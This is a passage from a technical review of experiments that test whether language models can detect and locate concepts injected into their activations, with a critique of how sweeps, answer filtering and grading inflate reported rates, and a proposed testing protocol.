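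The sweep covered ten concepts, 11 layers from 0 to 20 and seven strengths from 2 to 20. As in their yes-no sweep, these strengths are the lengths of the added vectors.

| Injected layer | Strength | Accuracy (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
| 11 to 20 | All tested | At or below chance |

The first three rows are among the best results in the sweep, but luck can't explain them. With 500 answers per setting, a model that guessed would rarely score above 14% in any setting. Some concepts reached 100%, including "illusions" at layer 1 and strength 2.

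Hahami and colleagues suggest that injections from layer 11 onward fail because the model has too few layers left to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a version with five sentences, they injected at layer 2 and used the logit lens to see when the right answer appeared. Accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. They also found that later layers gradually bring the residual stream back toward its normal course. The shortage of layers explains the failure at layer 20 better than the failure at layer 11, which still has about 20 layers after it. The smaller relative dose in later layers may also contribute.

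Godet introduced the localisation test in *Introspection via localization* (2025) and reported that it worked in models with only a few billion parameters. In a comment on *skepticism about introspection in llms*, he describes a version with five sentences, where chance is 20%, and says accuracy rises with model size. He argues that a model must have real access to its internal states to answer correctly.

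Godet says he didn't expect such small models to succeed. He suggests they may be able to introspect but be unwilling to say so, which would explain why they do badly when asked whether they detect anything. Another possible reason is that localisation is easier, because the model can compare the altered sentence with the unaltered ones. A model asked whether a single sentence received an injection must instead judge it against how it would normally process that sentence.

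The numbered-word task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* is similar, but it includes trials without an injection and lets the model answer "none". Zou and colleagues also repeated it with the numbers in random order, so the third word might be number 8. With shuffled numbers, Qwen3 4B located 44.5% of injections, Llama 3.1 8B 35.7% and Gemma 3 12B 62.4%. The models therefore don't rely on a fixed link between a position and a number.

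Llama's result shows the advantage of asking for a location. With shuffled digits, it reported an injection in 26 of 30 control trials, so its reports of detection were nearly worthless as evidence. But a general tendency to name a position can't produce more than 10% correct positions, and Llama scored more than three times that.

### Comparing two injections

Hahami and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. They injected the same concept into both, for example at strength 7 in the first and 3 in the second, and compared the logits for "1" and "2". They then swapped the strengths and asked again. A model that always prefers the first sentence is right once and wrong once, so chance is 50%. Both orders use the same two strengths, so the model can't use the total amount of disturbance to find the answer.

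At layer 3, accuracy was 83% for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for 2 and 6. Llama did worse on 3 and 5 than on 3 and 7, which suggests that it responds to how far apart the strengths are. That can't be the only factor, since 2 and 6 are as far apart as 3 and 7. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%, which is about chance.

This is evidence that information about strength affects the answer, but the model only needs to pick the sentence that stands out more, without estimating either strength. A model that can locate a single injected sentence might be able to use the same method here.

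### How training changes the results

In their paper on introspection fine-tuning, Hahami and colleagues gave both tests to three Llama models and three Gemma 4 models, using 1,000 concept vectors and strengths from 1 to 250. With five sentences, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than chance, even at its best layer and strength. The 3-billion model reached about 65% and the 8-billion model about 88%. In the comparison test with abstract concepts, the Gemma models' best results rose with model size, from about 85% to 95%.

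They then trained the Llama models to locate injections. Each training example had ten sentences with an injection in one of them, and the model learned to give that sentence's number. The layer and strength varied at random between examples. The table shows accuracy on concepts left out of training, averaged over all the layers and strengths tested.

| Model | Localisation before (chance 10%) | Localisation after | Comparison before (chance 50%) | Comparison after |
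|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Before training, the averages are far below the best results. The 8-billion-parameter model can locate injections very well, but only in a narrow range of settings.

The smallest model improved most. Training it on random noise vectors instead of concept vectors raised average localisation only to 14.9%, so the improvement did not come from learning to spot any large disturbance. The larger models may have gained less partly because of the choice of training layers. The final tests covered each model's full depth, but the paper lists training layers from 0 to 15, which cover all of the 1-billion-parameter model and only half of the 8-billion-parameter one.

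Hahami and colleagues also claim that the training carries over to the comparison test, on which they had not trained the models. The best example is a version of the 1-billion-parameter model that also learned to name the injected concept. Its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is hardly better than the 50% that a model would score if it ignored the injections. The starting score is strange because it is so far below 50%. Either the model tended to choose the weaker injection, which also requires information about strength, or the scoring was stricter than the paper describes.

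Accuracy at the best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which gives some support for the claim. But the larger models' best result was already 100% before training, so this measure can't show whether they improved. The evidence that training improves localisation is much stronger than the evidence that it teaches a general ability to read injections.

### Could attention find the injection by itself?

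A localisation score above chance shows that the model's answer depends on where the injection was, but the model may be using a very simple mechanism to find the location. An attention head weights each token in proportion to the exponential of the token's attention score, so an injection that raises the score by Δs multiplies that token's weight by e^Δs before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

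Suppose that a head gives each of ten sentences 10% of its attention, and that an injection raises the scores for one sentence by 2. Its share becomes

e² / (e² + 9) = 7.4 / 16.4 = 45%

and the other sentences get about 6% each. If the head also copies the number of the sentence it attends to most, the model gives the right answer. Nothing in this process has to represent an injection, or the fact that the altered state is the model's own. The same head could also compare two injections, if the stronger one attracts more attention.

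Something like this seems to happen. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured which sentence gained the most attention from the final token of the prompt. In every trial, the sentence with the injection gained the most attention in all 32 heads of layer 3. It's unlikely that every head in a layer is specialised for monitoring the model's own state. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model finds injections with the same general mechanisms it uses to process ordinary text.

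Zou and colleagues tested whether attention determines the answer. An injection at one word made the router heads, which influence the position the model names, attend more to the token just after that word. When the researchers left the injection in place but redirected these heads to the token after a different word, the models most often named that other word, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. The reported position therefore depends on where these heads attend.

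They don't think this rules out introspection. On their reading of Lindsey's criteria, detecting an unusual internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. Their evidence for the last condition comes from setting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection and the router heads to their values from a run with one. The models still answered "none" far more often than in a normal injection trial, so location information isn't always enough to produce a report, and some further process affects whether the model gives one.

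That argument is reasonable for their task, but it applies less well to the sentence tests, where the model has no "none" option and only has to decide the number. Even in their task, the extra step might only check whether any word stands out enough. Singh and colleagues' example, a rule that responds when an activation passes a threshold, would also have such a step.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection, but another control could settle some of it. A researcher could repeat the localisation test with the same injections, but ask the model to name any sentence, or the one it finds most interesting. If the model chose the injected sentence as often as it does when asked about injected thoughts, the injection would simply be drawing attention to that sentence, whatever the question. If it chose that sentence much less often, the model would at least be using the information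 selectively.

In a related check, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words in the list with the concept word, without injecting anything. The models rarely named its position, so they don't treat the word itself as a sign of an injection. But the concept word may not stand out much in a list of words, so the check doesn't show how the models would respond to something that attracted as much attention as an injection.

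Localisation also doesn't show whether the model knows what was injected. A model that detects injections without access to their content, as Lederman and Mahowald propose, could still give the right position every time.

### Whether the model meant to say a word

Lindsey has a test in which the content of the injection matters. He gave a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually said it was an accident, which was true.

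Lindsey then repeated the conversation with an injection on the tokens of the sentence before the forced word. If the model checks what it had been about to say, an injected "bread" might convince it that it had planned to say "bread". With the injection, Opus 4.1 did accept the word as intended more often, and it made up reasons for having thought of it. In one case it gave an explanation, noticed that it was odd and took it back, but he still counted this as a claim of intention.

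He compared the conditions over 50 random pairs of sentence and word, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model had called the word an accident:

| Injection | How it compares with the matching injection | Effect on how often Opus 4.1 calls the word an accident |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept as the forced word, on the sentence | Baseline | Much less often at some layers |
| An unrelated concept, on the sentence | Same tokens and strength, different content | No comparable drop |
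| The same concept as the forced word, on the later question | Same content, but after the forced word | No comparable drop |

Injecting an unrelated concept is the most useful control for strength. It disturbs the same tokens at the same strength, and because Lindsey chose the words at random, the unrelated vectors should be about as long on average as the matching ones. If injection simply made the model confused or agreeable, an unrelated concept would also make it accept "bread". When Lindsey compared models, he measured how far the matching concept reduced the apology rate below the lower of two baselines, the rate with no injection and the rate with an unrelated concept. A general tendency to stop apologising under injection therefore couldn't count as success. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops.

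The injection on the later question controls for the possibility that the model accepted "bread" because the concept was active while it was answering. If that were the reason, this injection should have worked at least as well. It didn't, so the concept apparently has to be present before the forced word.

This control still leaves two explanations. The model may consult a stored representation of what it was about to say, which is how Lindsey interprets the result. Or the injection may make the sentence seem more related to bread, so that "bread" looks like a natural answer when the model processes the sentence again. Lindsey's transcription check doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a model could transcribe every word correctly and still have a representation of the whole sentence that is slightly related to bread. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between remembering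 an intention and working it out again from the text.

Either way, the test gives better evidence that the model uses the injected content than a correct naming of the concept does. Injecting "bread" doesn't obviously favour "I meant to say that" over "that was an accident", and whether it does depends on which word Lindsey inserted into the model's response.

This result doesn't directly support the detection results, though. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. So even if the model introspects in this task, it might not be introspecting when it says it detects an injected thought.

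### Models trained to detect injections

Without training for the task, models report only a minority of injections, possibly because the information needed for a report is never available to the layers that produce the answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this by training seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injections. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through each model.

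Half of their injection-related training examples contained a concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. The rest included trials with no injection and trials with a random vector of the same length. In both, the right answer was that there was no injected concept. A model that answered "yes" to any disturbance of that size would have failed the random-vector trials.

They then tested the models on 121 concepts that hadn't appeared in training. These are some of the results:

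| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct identification after | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that later layers can get enough information to detect an injection and often to name it. A simple theory explains why that should be possible. Suppose that a model's activations vary around an average for each prompt, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much they normally vary in each direction. The best linear detector can then separate injected from normal activations by

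α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

standard deviations. An injection is easier to detect if it is stronger, or if it points in a direction along which activations normally vary little.

The theory correctly predicts that detection rises steeply with strength. In Gemma, detection rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. But this rise is steeper than the formula allows. When fitted to the rates at α = 1 and 2, the formula predicts about 29% detection at α = 0.5 and 10% false positives, but both were zero. The trained model must be doing something more abrupt than applying a single linear detector.

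Gemma also learned to detect a particular kind of vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested it with vectors of the same length calculated in other ways. When a method produced vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or higher to the original concept vector, Gemma detected 64 to 96% of them. When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9%, and it detected none of the random directions.

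The held-out concepts are a less demanding test than they first appear, because all the training and test vectors came from the same prompt with the same average of 152 household words subtracted. The vectors may share a component that comes from the subtraction, and the model could have learned to respond to that component whatever the concept. This would explain how the model detects injections, but not how it names the concepts correctly. The naming results have a different weakness, since the injected vector can supply the names directly.

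Training also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa used injections to steer five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often after training than before. This was partly because, at high strengths, the untrained models more often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer.

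So a trained model's success doesn't show that the original model uses the same information. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa found some continuity between the two models. In trained Gemma, the later layers gradually turn the effects of different concept vectors toward a common direction, and a simple linear map predicts where they end up. The effects in the original model were nearly as predictable, but the direction they led to did not trigger detection in the trained model. Training seems to have redirected an existing process toward producing a report.

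A much smaller change gives better evidence about the original model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to make the model report and name an injected concept when there was one and deny an injection when there wasn't. They added the same vector to the output of one feed-forward layer in every trial, so it contains no information about whether there was an injection. Any difference in the answers must come from something the original network already computes.

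The added vector improved reporting on 100 concepts left out of its training, but hardly changed which injection layers worked best. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive about reporting injections, without changing the underlying mechanism. This suggests that the original model has the information needed to report some injections but fails to report them. The result doesn't show whether that information is a representation of an injected thought or some other effect of the injection that the added vector turns into a "yes".

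## How sweeps and scoring rules change the reported result

Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B located 88% of injections at its best layer and strength, but only about 17% on average over a wider range of settings. Both figures, reported by Hahami and colleagues, are correct. Most studies of injected thoughts lead with a single rate, which depends on which settings the researchers report, which trials they count and how they grade answers. The effect of each choice depends on injection strength, because stronger injections also produce more answers that are unreadable or hard to grade.

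### Reporting the best cell

Suppose that a researcher sweeps 15 layers and five strengths, which makes 75 cells, and runs 50 trials in each. Suppose also that the model's true success rate is 10% everywhere, so layer and strength make no difference. Each cell should then have about five successes, but some will have more by luck. If F(k) is the probability that one cell has at most k successes, and the cells are independent, then

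P(best cell has at most k successes) = F(k)⁷⁵

| Successes k | Rate | One cell has at most k | All 75 cells have at most k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18% | 0.9755 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.9906 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 22% | 0.9968 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 24% | 0.9990 | 0.93 |

The highest-scoring cell would typically show a rate of 20 or 22%, about twice the true rate. The researcher would also report a "best layer" that was no better than any other.

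In real sweeps, the cells' rates tend to rise and fall together because neighbouring layers and strengths have similar effects and the cells usually use the same concepts. If the 75 cells varied like ten independent ones, the highest measured rate would typically be about 16%. More trials also bring the highest measured rate closer to the true rate. Lederman and Mahowald also used 75 cells for Qwen3-235B, but with 821 concepts in each. With that many trials, if every cell had a true rate of 10%, the highest measured rate would be only about 12.5%.

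Lindsey's 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 is the best result from 75 cells of 50 trials each, so it is probably somewhat too high. But luck can't account for all of it. If the true rate were 3% in every cell, about the highest false positive rate consistent with his control trials, the best cell would typically show 10%, and the chance that any cell reached 20% would be less than 1 in 5,000.

The control trials don't have the same bias. When α is 0, the layer makes no difference, so there is only one control cell. A researcher who subtracts its false positive rate is therefore comparing the best of many measurements with a single one. A fairer comparison would run the same sweep with random vectors and take the best cell from that sweep too.

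Researchers usually correct for this by choosing the cell using some of the concepts and reporting the rate on the others. In the example above, the second group would average 10% whichever cell was chosen. The concepts should be split, rather than the trials, because repeated trials with "bread" share one vector, which may happen to suit a particular layer. Researchers can then swap the two groups and average the results, so that every concept counts toward the reported rate.

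After finding the best layer, Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 there on 250 names and words in five categories, nearly all of them new, and it had some success in every category. This is good evidence that the result at that layer was not a fluke, though it doesn't confirm the 20% figure.

Testing the chosen cell on new concepts doesn't show whether the result depends on the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald chose Qwen's early layers because the first-person advantage was large there, but most of it disappeared when the prompts were equally long. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts at a single cell per model. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections without false positives when the prompt claimed that only 20% of trials contained one and told the model to be conservative. When the prompt described what an injection might feel like, or just asked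 whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models detected fewer injections and gave more false positives. Researchers should therefore also test the chosen cell with a prompt that wasn't used to choose it.

Conditions tested with few trials can show a promising effect that shrinks with more data. Ferrara compared the same test items with and without an intervention. In one set of runs, Mistral 7B's sensitivity (d′) was 0.538 after 68 such pairs and 0.370 after 74. In a larger set of 3,646 pairs, its d′ was 0.022.

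### Leaving out incoherent answers

A garbled answer tells a researcher little about introspection, so it seems reasonable to leave it out. But a strong injection can make most answers incoherent, and the rate then describes only the few that remain. Here are two imaginary cells:

| | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 100 |
| Coherent answers | 95 | 10 |
| Detections among them | 19 | 5 |
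| Detections as a share of coherent answers | 20% | 50% |
| Detections as a share of all trials | 19% | 5% |
| Possible rate if every answer had been coherent | 19 to 24% | 5 to 95% |

Leaving out the incoherent answers makes detection appear to rise from 20% to 50%, although the model reported an injection in far fewer trials. In the last row, 90 answers are left out. Had the model answered coherently in those trials, the detection rate could have been anywhere from 5%, if all 90 answers were denials, to 95%, if all were detections. We can't estimate the rate from the ten coherent answers because they may come from unusual trials, such as those with the shortest vectors.

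The averaging method also changes the result. The mean of the two filtered rates is 35%. Pooling the coherent answers gives 24 detections out of 105, or 23%, and counting every trial gives 12%.

Lederman and Mahowald calculate detection rates among coherent answers. They count a denial of having thoughts at all as coherent, which is cautious because excluding these denials would raise the rate. They keep an injection strength only if at least 5% of answers are coherent at every layer. With 821 concepts, a layer could meet that threshold with about 41 coherent answers. If the model claimed a detection in half of those, the reported rate would be 50%, even though the model had reported an injection in only about 2.5% of trials.

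The filter probably had little effect on Qwen's highest rate, 53.9% at layer 30, because Qwen stayed highly coherent in early and middle layers at low to moderate strengths. The rates for strength 6 and for the latest layers, where coherence collapsed, are less certain.

Lederman and Mahowald also kept only strengths with a detection rate of at least 25% at their best layer, which selects on the result itself. This rule removed strengths 3 to 6 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the 31.7% they report for Llama's best layer is an average over only the strengths that had met the 25% threshold.

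Lindsey counts an incoherent answer as a failure, which gives the lower end of each range in the table, so an increase in his success rate can't come from discarding incoherent answers. However, a drop in the rate at high injection strength may only reflect more incoherent answers.

These rules make the best-known rates hard to compare:

| Model and rate | What the answer must do | Trials counted | Cells reported |
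|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, about 20% | Claim an injection, then name the concept | All injection trials | The best layer and strength |
| Gemma 3 27B, about 39% | Claim an injection | All injection trials | One cell, chosen for its introspection rate |
| Qwen3-235B, 53.9% | Claim an injection | Those with coherent answers | The best layer, averaged over five strengths |

Qwen's best rate of correct identification, 13.9%, is the figure most comparable to the 20% for Opus. It still leaves out incoherent answers, so these results give no reason to think that Qwen is better at identification than Opus.

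Counting unreadable replies as "no" isn't always cautious. Ferrara asked models to reply in a fixed format and normally dropped a pair if his software couldn't read one or both replies. On the 11,216 complete pairs, this gave a d′ of 0.0039. Counting unreadable replies as "no" changed it to −0.122, because interventions made such replies more common. But the same rule gave a d′ of 0.83 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose readable answers never varied. This apparent ability came almost entirely from a difference between conditions in how often its replies were unreadable. Reporting the result under both rules, along with the share of unreadable replies in each condition, would expose either problem.

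### Models that tolerate different doses

A comparison between models also depends on the dose used. Suppose that two models both detect 40% of injections at their best dose, 10% at half that dose and 20% at double. The first does best at a relative dose of 1 and the second at 2. At a dose of 1, the first model appears to be four times as good as the second (40% against 10%), but at a dose of 2, the second appears to be twice as good as the first (40% against 20%). Measuring strength as a relative dose doesn't prevent this, because it removes differences in vector length but not differences in how strong an injection each model tolerates.

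Lederman and Mahowald tested both of the open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, at strengths 4, 5 and 6. Llama detected fewer than 25% of injections at these strengths even at its best layer, but it did better at strengths 7 to 10. Comparing the models only at the shared strengths would have made Llama look much worse than it is.

The measured benefit of removing Gemma's refusal direction also depends on which injection strengths are compared. When Macar and colleagues tested both versions at the same strength, 2, removal raised detection by 53 percentage points. Compared with the original model's best rate, at strength 4, the gain is about 25 points, or about 17 after subtracting the modified model's false positives. This second comparison is a better guide to how much the change improves on what Gemma could already do.

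Comparing each model at its own best cell, as Lindsey does, avoids penalising a model for needing a different injection strength. But a cell can come out best partly by luck, which inflates low success rates the most in relative terms. A model with a true rate of 3% in all 75 cells would typically show a rate of 10% in its best one. The lead of Opus 4 and 4.1 is probably real, but small differences among the other Claude models could easily be noise. Lindsey found no strong relationship between those models' performance and their capability, but noisy estimates would make one harder to see.

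Choosing each model's best cell on separate concepts removes this inflation, as long as the sweep extends past every model's best dose. Researchers could also compare detection at doses that change each model's output equally, for example by raising the dose until each model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text have shifted by the same amount. This would show whether one model detects more for a given amount of disturbance, but not which model has the higher peak detection rate.

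### What the grader adds

Even with the right cells and trials, someone has to decide whether an answer counts as a detection. Let p be the true detection rate, m the share of detections that the grader misses, and e the share of other answers that it wrongly marks as detections. Then

observed rate = (1 − m)p + e(1 − p)

Suppose the model detects the injection in 5% of trials, and the grader misses 10% of real detections and counts 5% of non-detections as detections. The observed rate is then about 9%, and about half of the apparent detections are grading errors. Control trials give only a rough idea of how often the grader counts a non-detection as a detection, because a denial is usually plain and easy to grade when nothing has been injected. After an injection, the model may deny an injected thought and then mention the injected concept anyway, for example by remarking that the ocean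 is calm. This type of grading error could therefore become more common as injection strength rises, and would then follow the same curve as real detections.

Lindsey's instructions to his grader are fairly strict. An answer fails if its first word is the concept, or if the model says it detects "a bread", as though it had seen one. However, his examples of acceptable answers include "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the concept. That sentence doesn't mention an injection, and the model could produce it just because the injection made the word more likely, much as it could complete "I am thinking about" with the same word. It would be useful to know what share of the successes took this form.

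The studies also handle hedged answers differently. Lindsey's grader accepts a tentative answer such as "I think I detect an injected thought about [the concept]", while Lederman and Mahowald's prompt has a separate category for uncertain answers.

Lederman and Mahowald's lenient rule for scoring concept identification accepts related words, so a model that always guesses the same word gets some credit. About ten of their 821 concepts are closely related to apples, including fruit, cherry, lemon and juice, so a model that always answered "apple" would be marked correct just over 1% of the time. That is too little to explain Qwen's best identification rates, but a model with a wider range of vague guesses could score higher.

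In both studies, the researchers also tell the grader which concept they injected, which may make it more lenient with vague answers. An easy check is to grade the same answers again with the wrong concept in the instructions. If the grader still marks 4% as correct, about four points of the original rate could come from leniency. Lindsey avoided this problem when testing whether a model can separate a thought from a text by having the grader pick the concept from a list of ten without being told the answer.

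Requiring a fixed format leaves less to the grader's judgment, but it can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. When Macar and colleagues made the models answer "Detection: Yes" or "Detection: No", Gemma's detections largely disappeared, while Qwen's did not. A study that used only this format could have concluded that Gemma cannot detect injections.

### A null result with a check on the test itself

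If a study finds no detection, the model may be unable to report its internal state, or the test may be too insensitive to register a report. Ferrara's study is useful because it includes a model that should pass. His eight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, had to say whether their computation had changed on items from 12 standard benchmarks. Each item appeared in four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison tests |
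|---|---|---|
| Intervention | An altered activation | The ability in question |
| Sham | No alteration | Whether the model claims a change regardless |
| Random direction | A meaningless change to the activation | Whether it reports any disturbance |
| Text-only observer | The visible text, without any alteration | Whether a reader could reach the same answer |

Ferrara meant the random directions to match the intervention in effect as well as length. A random vector usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful one of the same length, so comparing by length alone favours the meaningful vector. He measured effect as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the change, which is 0 if they are identical. For Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence was 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the intervention. For Mistral 7B, the random direction was about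 40% more disruptive than the intervention. For the other six models, he matched only length.

He also varied the dose in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, which produced the 11,216 pairs. Their pooled AUROC was 0.5007. This is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. For yes-or-no answers it has a simple form:

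AUROC = 0.5 + (detection rate − false positive rate) / 2

An AUROC of 0.5007 means that the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often with an intervention than without one. A detection rate of 20% with no false positives would have given an AUROC of 0.60. Ferrara's statistical test puts the AUROC's advantage over chance below 0.0015, so a 20% detection rate with no false positives would have been obvious.

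To check that the whole procedure could register a success, he trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions that replaced part of its activations with a random direction. On 100 directions not used in training, the copy reported all 100 interventions, and it made no false claims in 100 sham runs. Its d′ was 5.15, the highest value possible with this many trials, because the calculation replaces rates of 100% and 0% with 99.5% and 0.5% to keep d′ finite.

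The trained copy's results rule out a broken procedure. They are weaker evidence that the test would detect a faint ability, because the copy had learned to give clear answers about one kind of change. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on nearly every trial, and Mistral answered "yes" on about nine in ten, so the yes-no margin could have shifted without changing their answers.

Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on intervention runs, and it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara suggests that the signal reaches the stated confidence but not the choice of words. A more ordinary explanation is that the intervention made the model less certain of everything. The AUROC was also the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara didn't correct for having picked it. Comparing confidence under the intervention with confidence under the matched random direction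 would help distinguish these explanations.

The random directions had a surprisingly large effect on some models. GLM-4-9B claimed a change on 38% of random-direction runs, compared with about 7% of intervention runs and 5% of sham runs. Judged only on the random and sham runs, it would have looked like a fairly good detector. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general. That seems right, but it also means the null result applies to his chosen interventions, not to every change in the models' activations.

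Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 also claimed changes more often than their text-only observers did, by 50 and 30 percentage points. Here the observers saw only the original task, because the models had not yet written an answer. Neither model distinguished real changes from sham runs better than chance, so the gaps show only that the models were more likely to answer "yes" about themselves.

What carries over to concept injection is the design, particularly random vectors matched by effect and a trained model that ought to pass.

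### A protocol for testing injected thoughts

A reader with access to an open-weight model could use the following steps to test whether the model can report injected concepts, and to rule out most of the artefacts that injection strength can cause.

1. Divide the concepts into two groups before starting. Use one to choose the layer and dose, and report results from the other, with a second prompt as a check. This excludes a rate that comes from a lucky cell. With 50 reporting concepts, one trial each and a measured rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 33%. With 200 concepts, it narrows to about 15 to 26%.

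2. Sweep the relative dose at several layers, for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The zero dose excludes a general habit of claiming injections, and 1,000 trials without a false positive would put that habit below about 0.3%. Using relative doses excludes differences between layers or models that come only from the length of their vectors. The sweep should continue until answers break down at every layer, which excludes a "best" dose that is merely the highest one tested.

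3. Plot every kind of answer at every cell as a share of all trials. Useful categories are a detection with the right name, a detection with a wrong name or none, a denial, an answer in another character's voice and an incoherent answer. This excludes a rising rate that comes from discarding failures, and it shows when a model has lost its role. Grading the answers again with the wrong concept excludes credit for vague guesses.

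4. At the same cells, ask control questions that match the detection question in length, set-up and starting margin, and record the yes-no margin for each. They exclude a push toward "yes", and those whose right answer is "yes" also exclude a general loss of certainty.

5. Inject random vectors at the same cells, with one set matched to the concept vectors in length and another matched in their effect on next-token probabilities. This excludes a response to disturbance of any kind. If researchers pick the best cell for concept vectors, they should do the same for random ones.

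6. Repeat the chosen cells with the injection stopped before the answer begins. This excludes a direct push on the model's words as it writes. Stopping before the question excludes most of the damage to how the model reads it, although the earlier tokens still carry the effects of the injection.

7. Run one test in which the strength stays fixed and only the right answer changes, such as asking which of ten sentences received the injection, with the labels shuffled. This excludes anything that the injection does equally to all the possible answers. Asking the model to name any sentence, with the same injections in place, excludes the possibility that the altered sentence simply attracts attention whatever the question.

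8. If the model fails, train a copy to report injections and put it through the same steps with new concepts. A success excludes a procedure that could not have registered detection. Adding some weaker injections would show how small an effect the test can find.

The main sweep takes the most work because eight layers, six nonzero doses and 400 concepts require 19,200 written answers. The margins in step 4 need only one pass through the model per question. A researcher could therefore measure them first and avoid grading thousands of answers from cells where the margin on the detection question shifts no more than it does on the controls.
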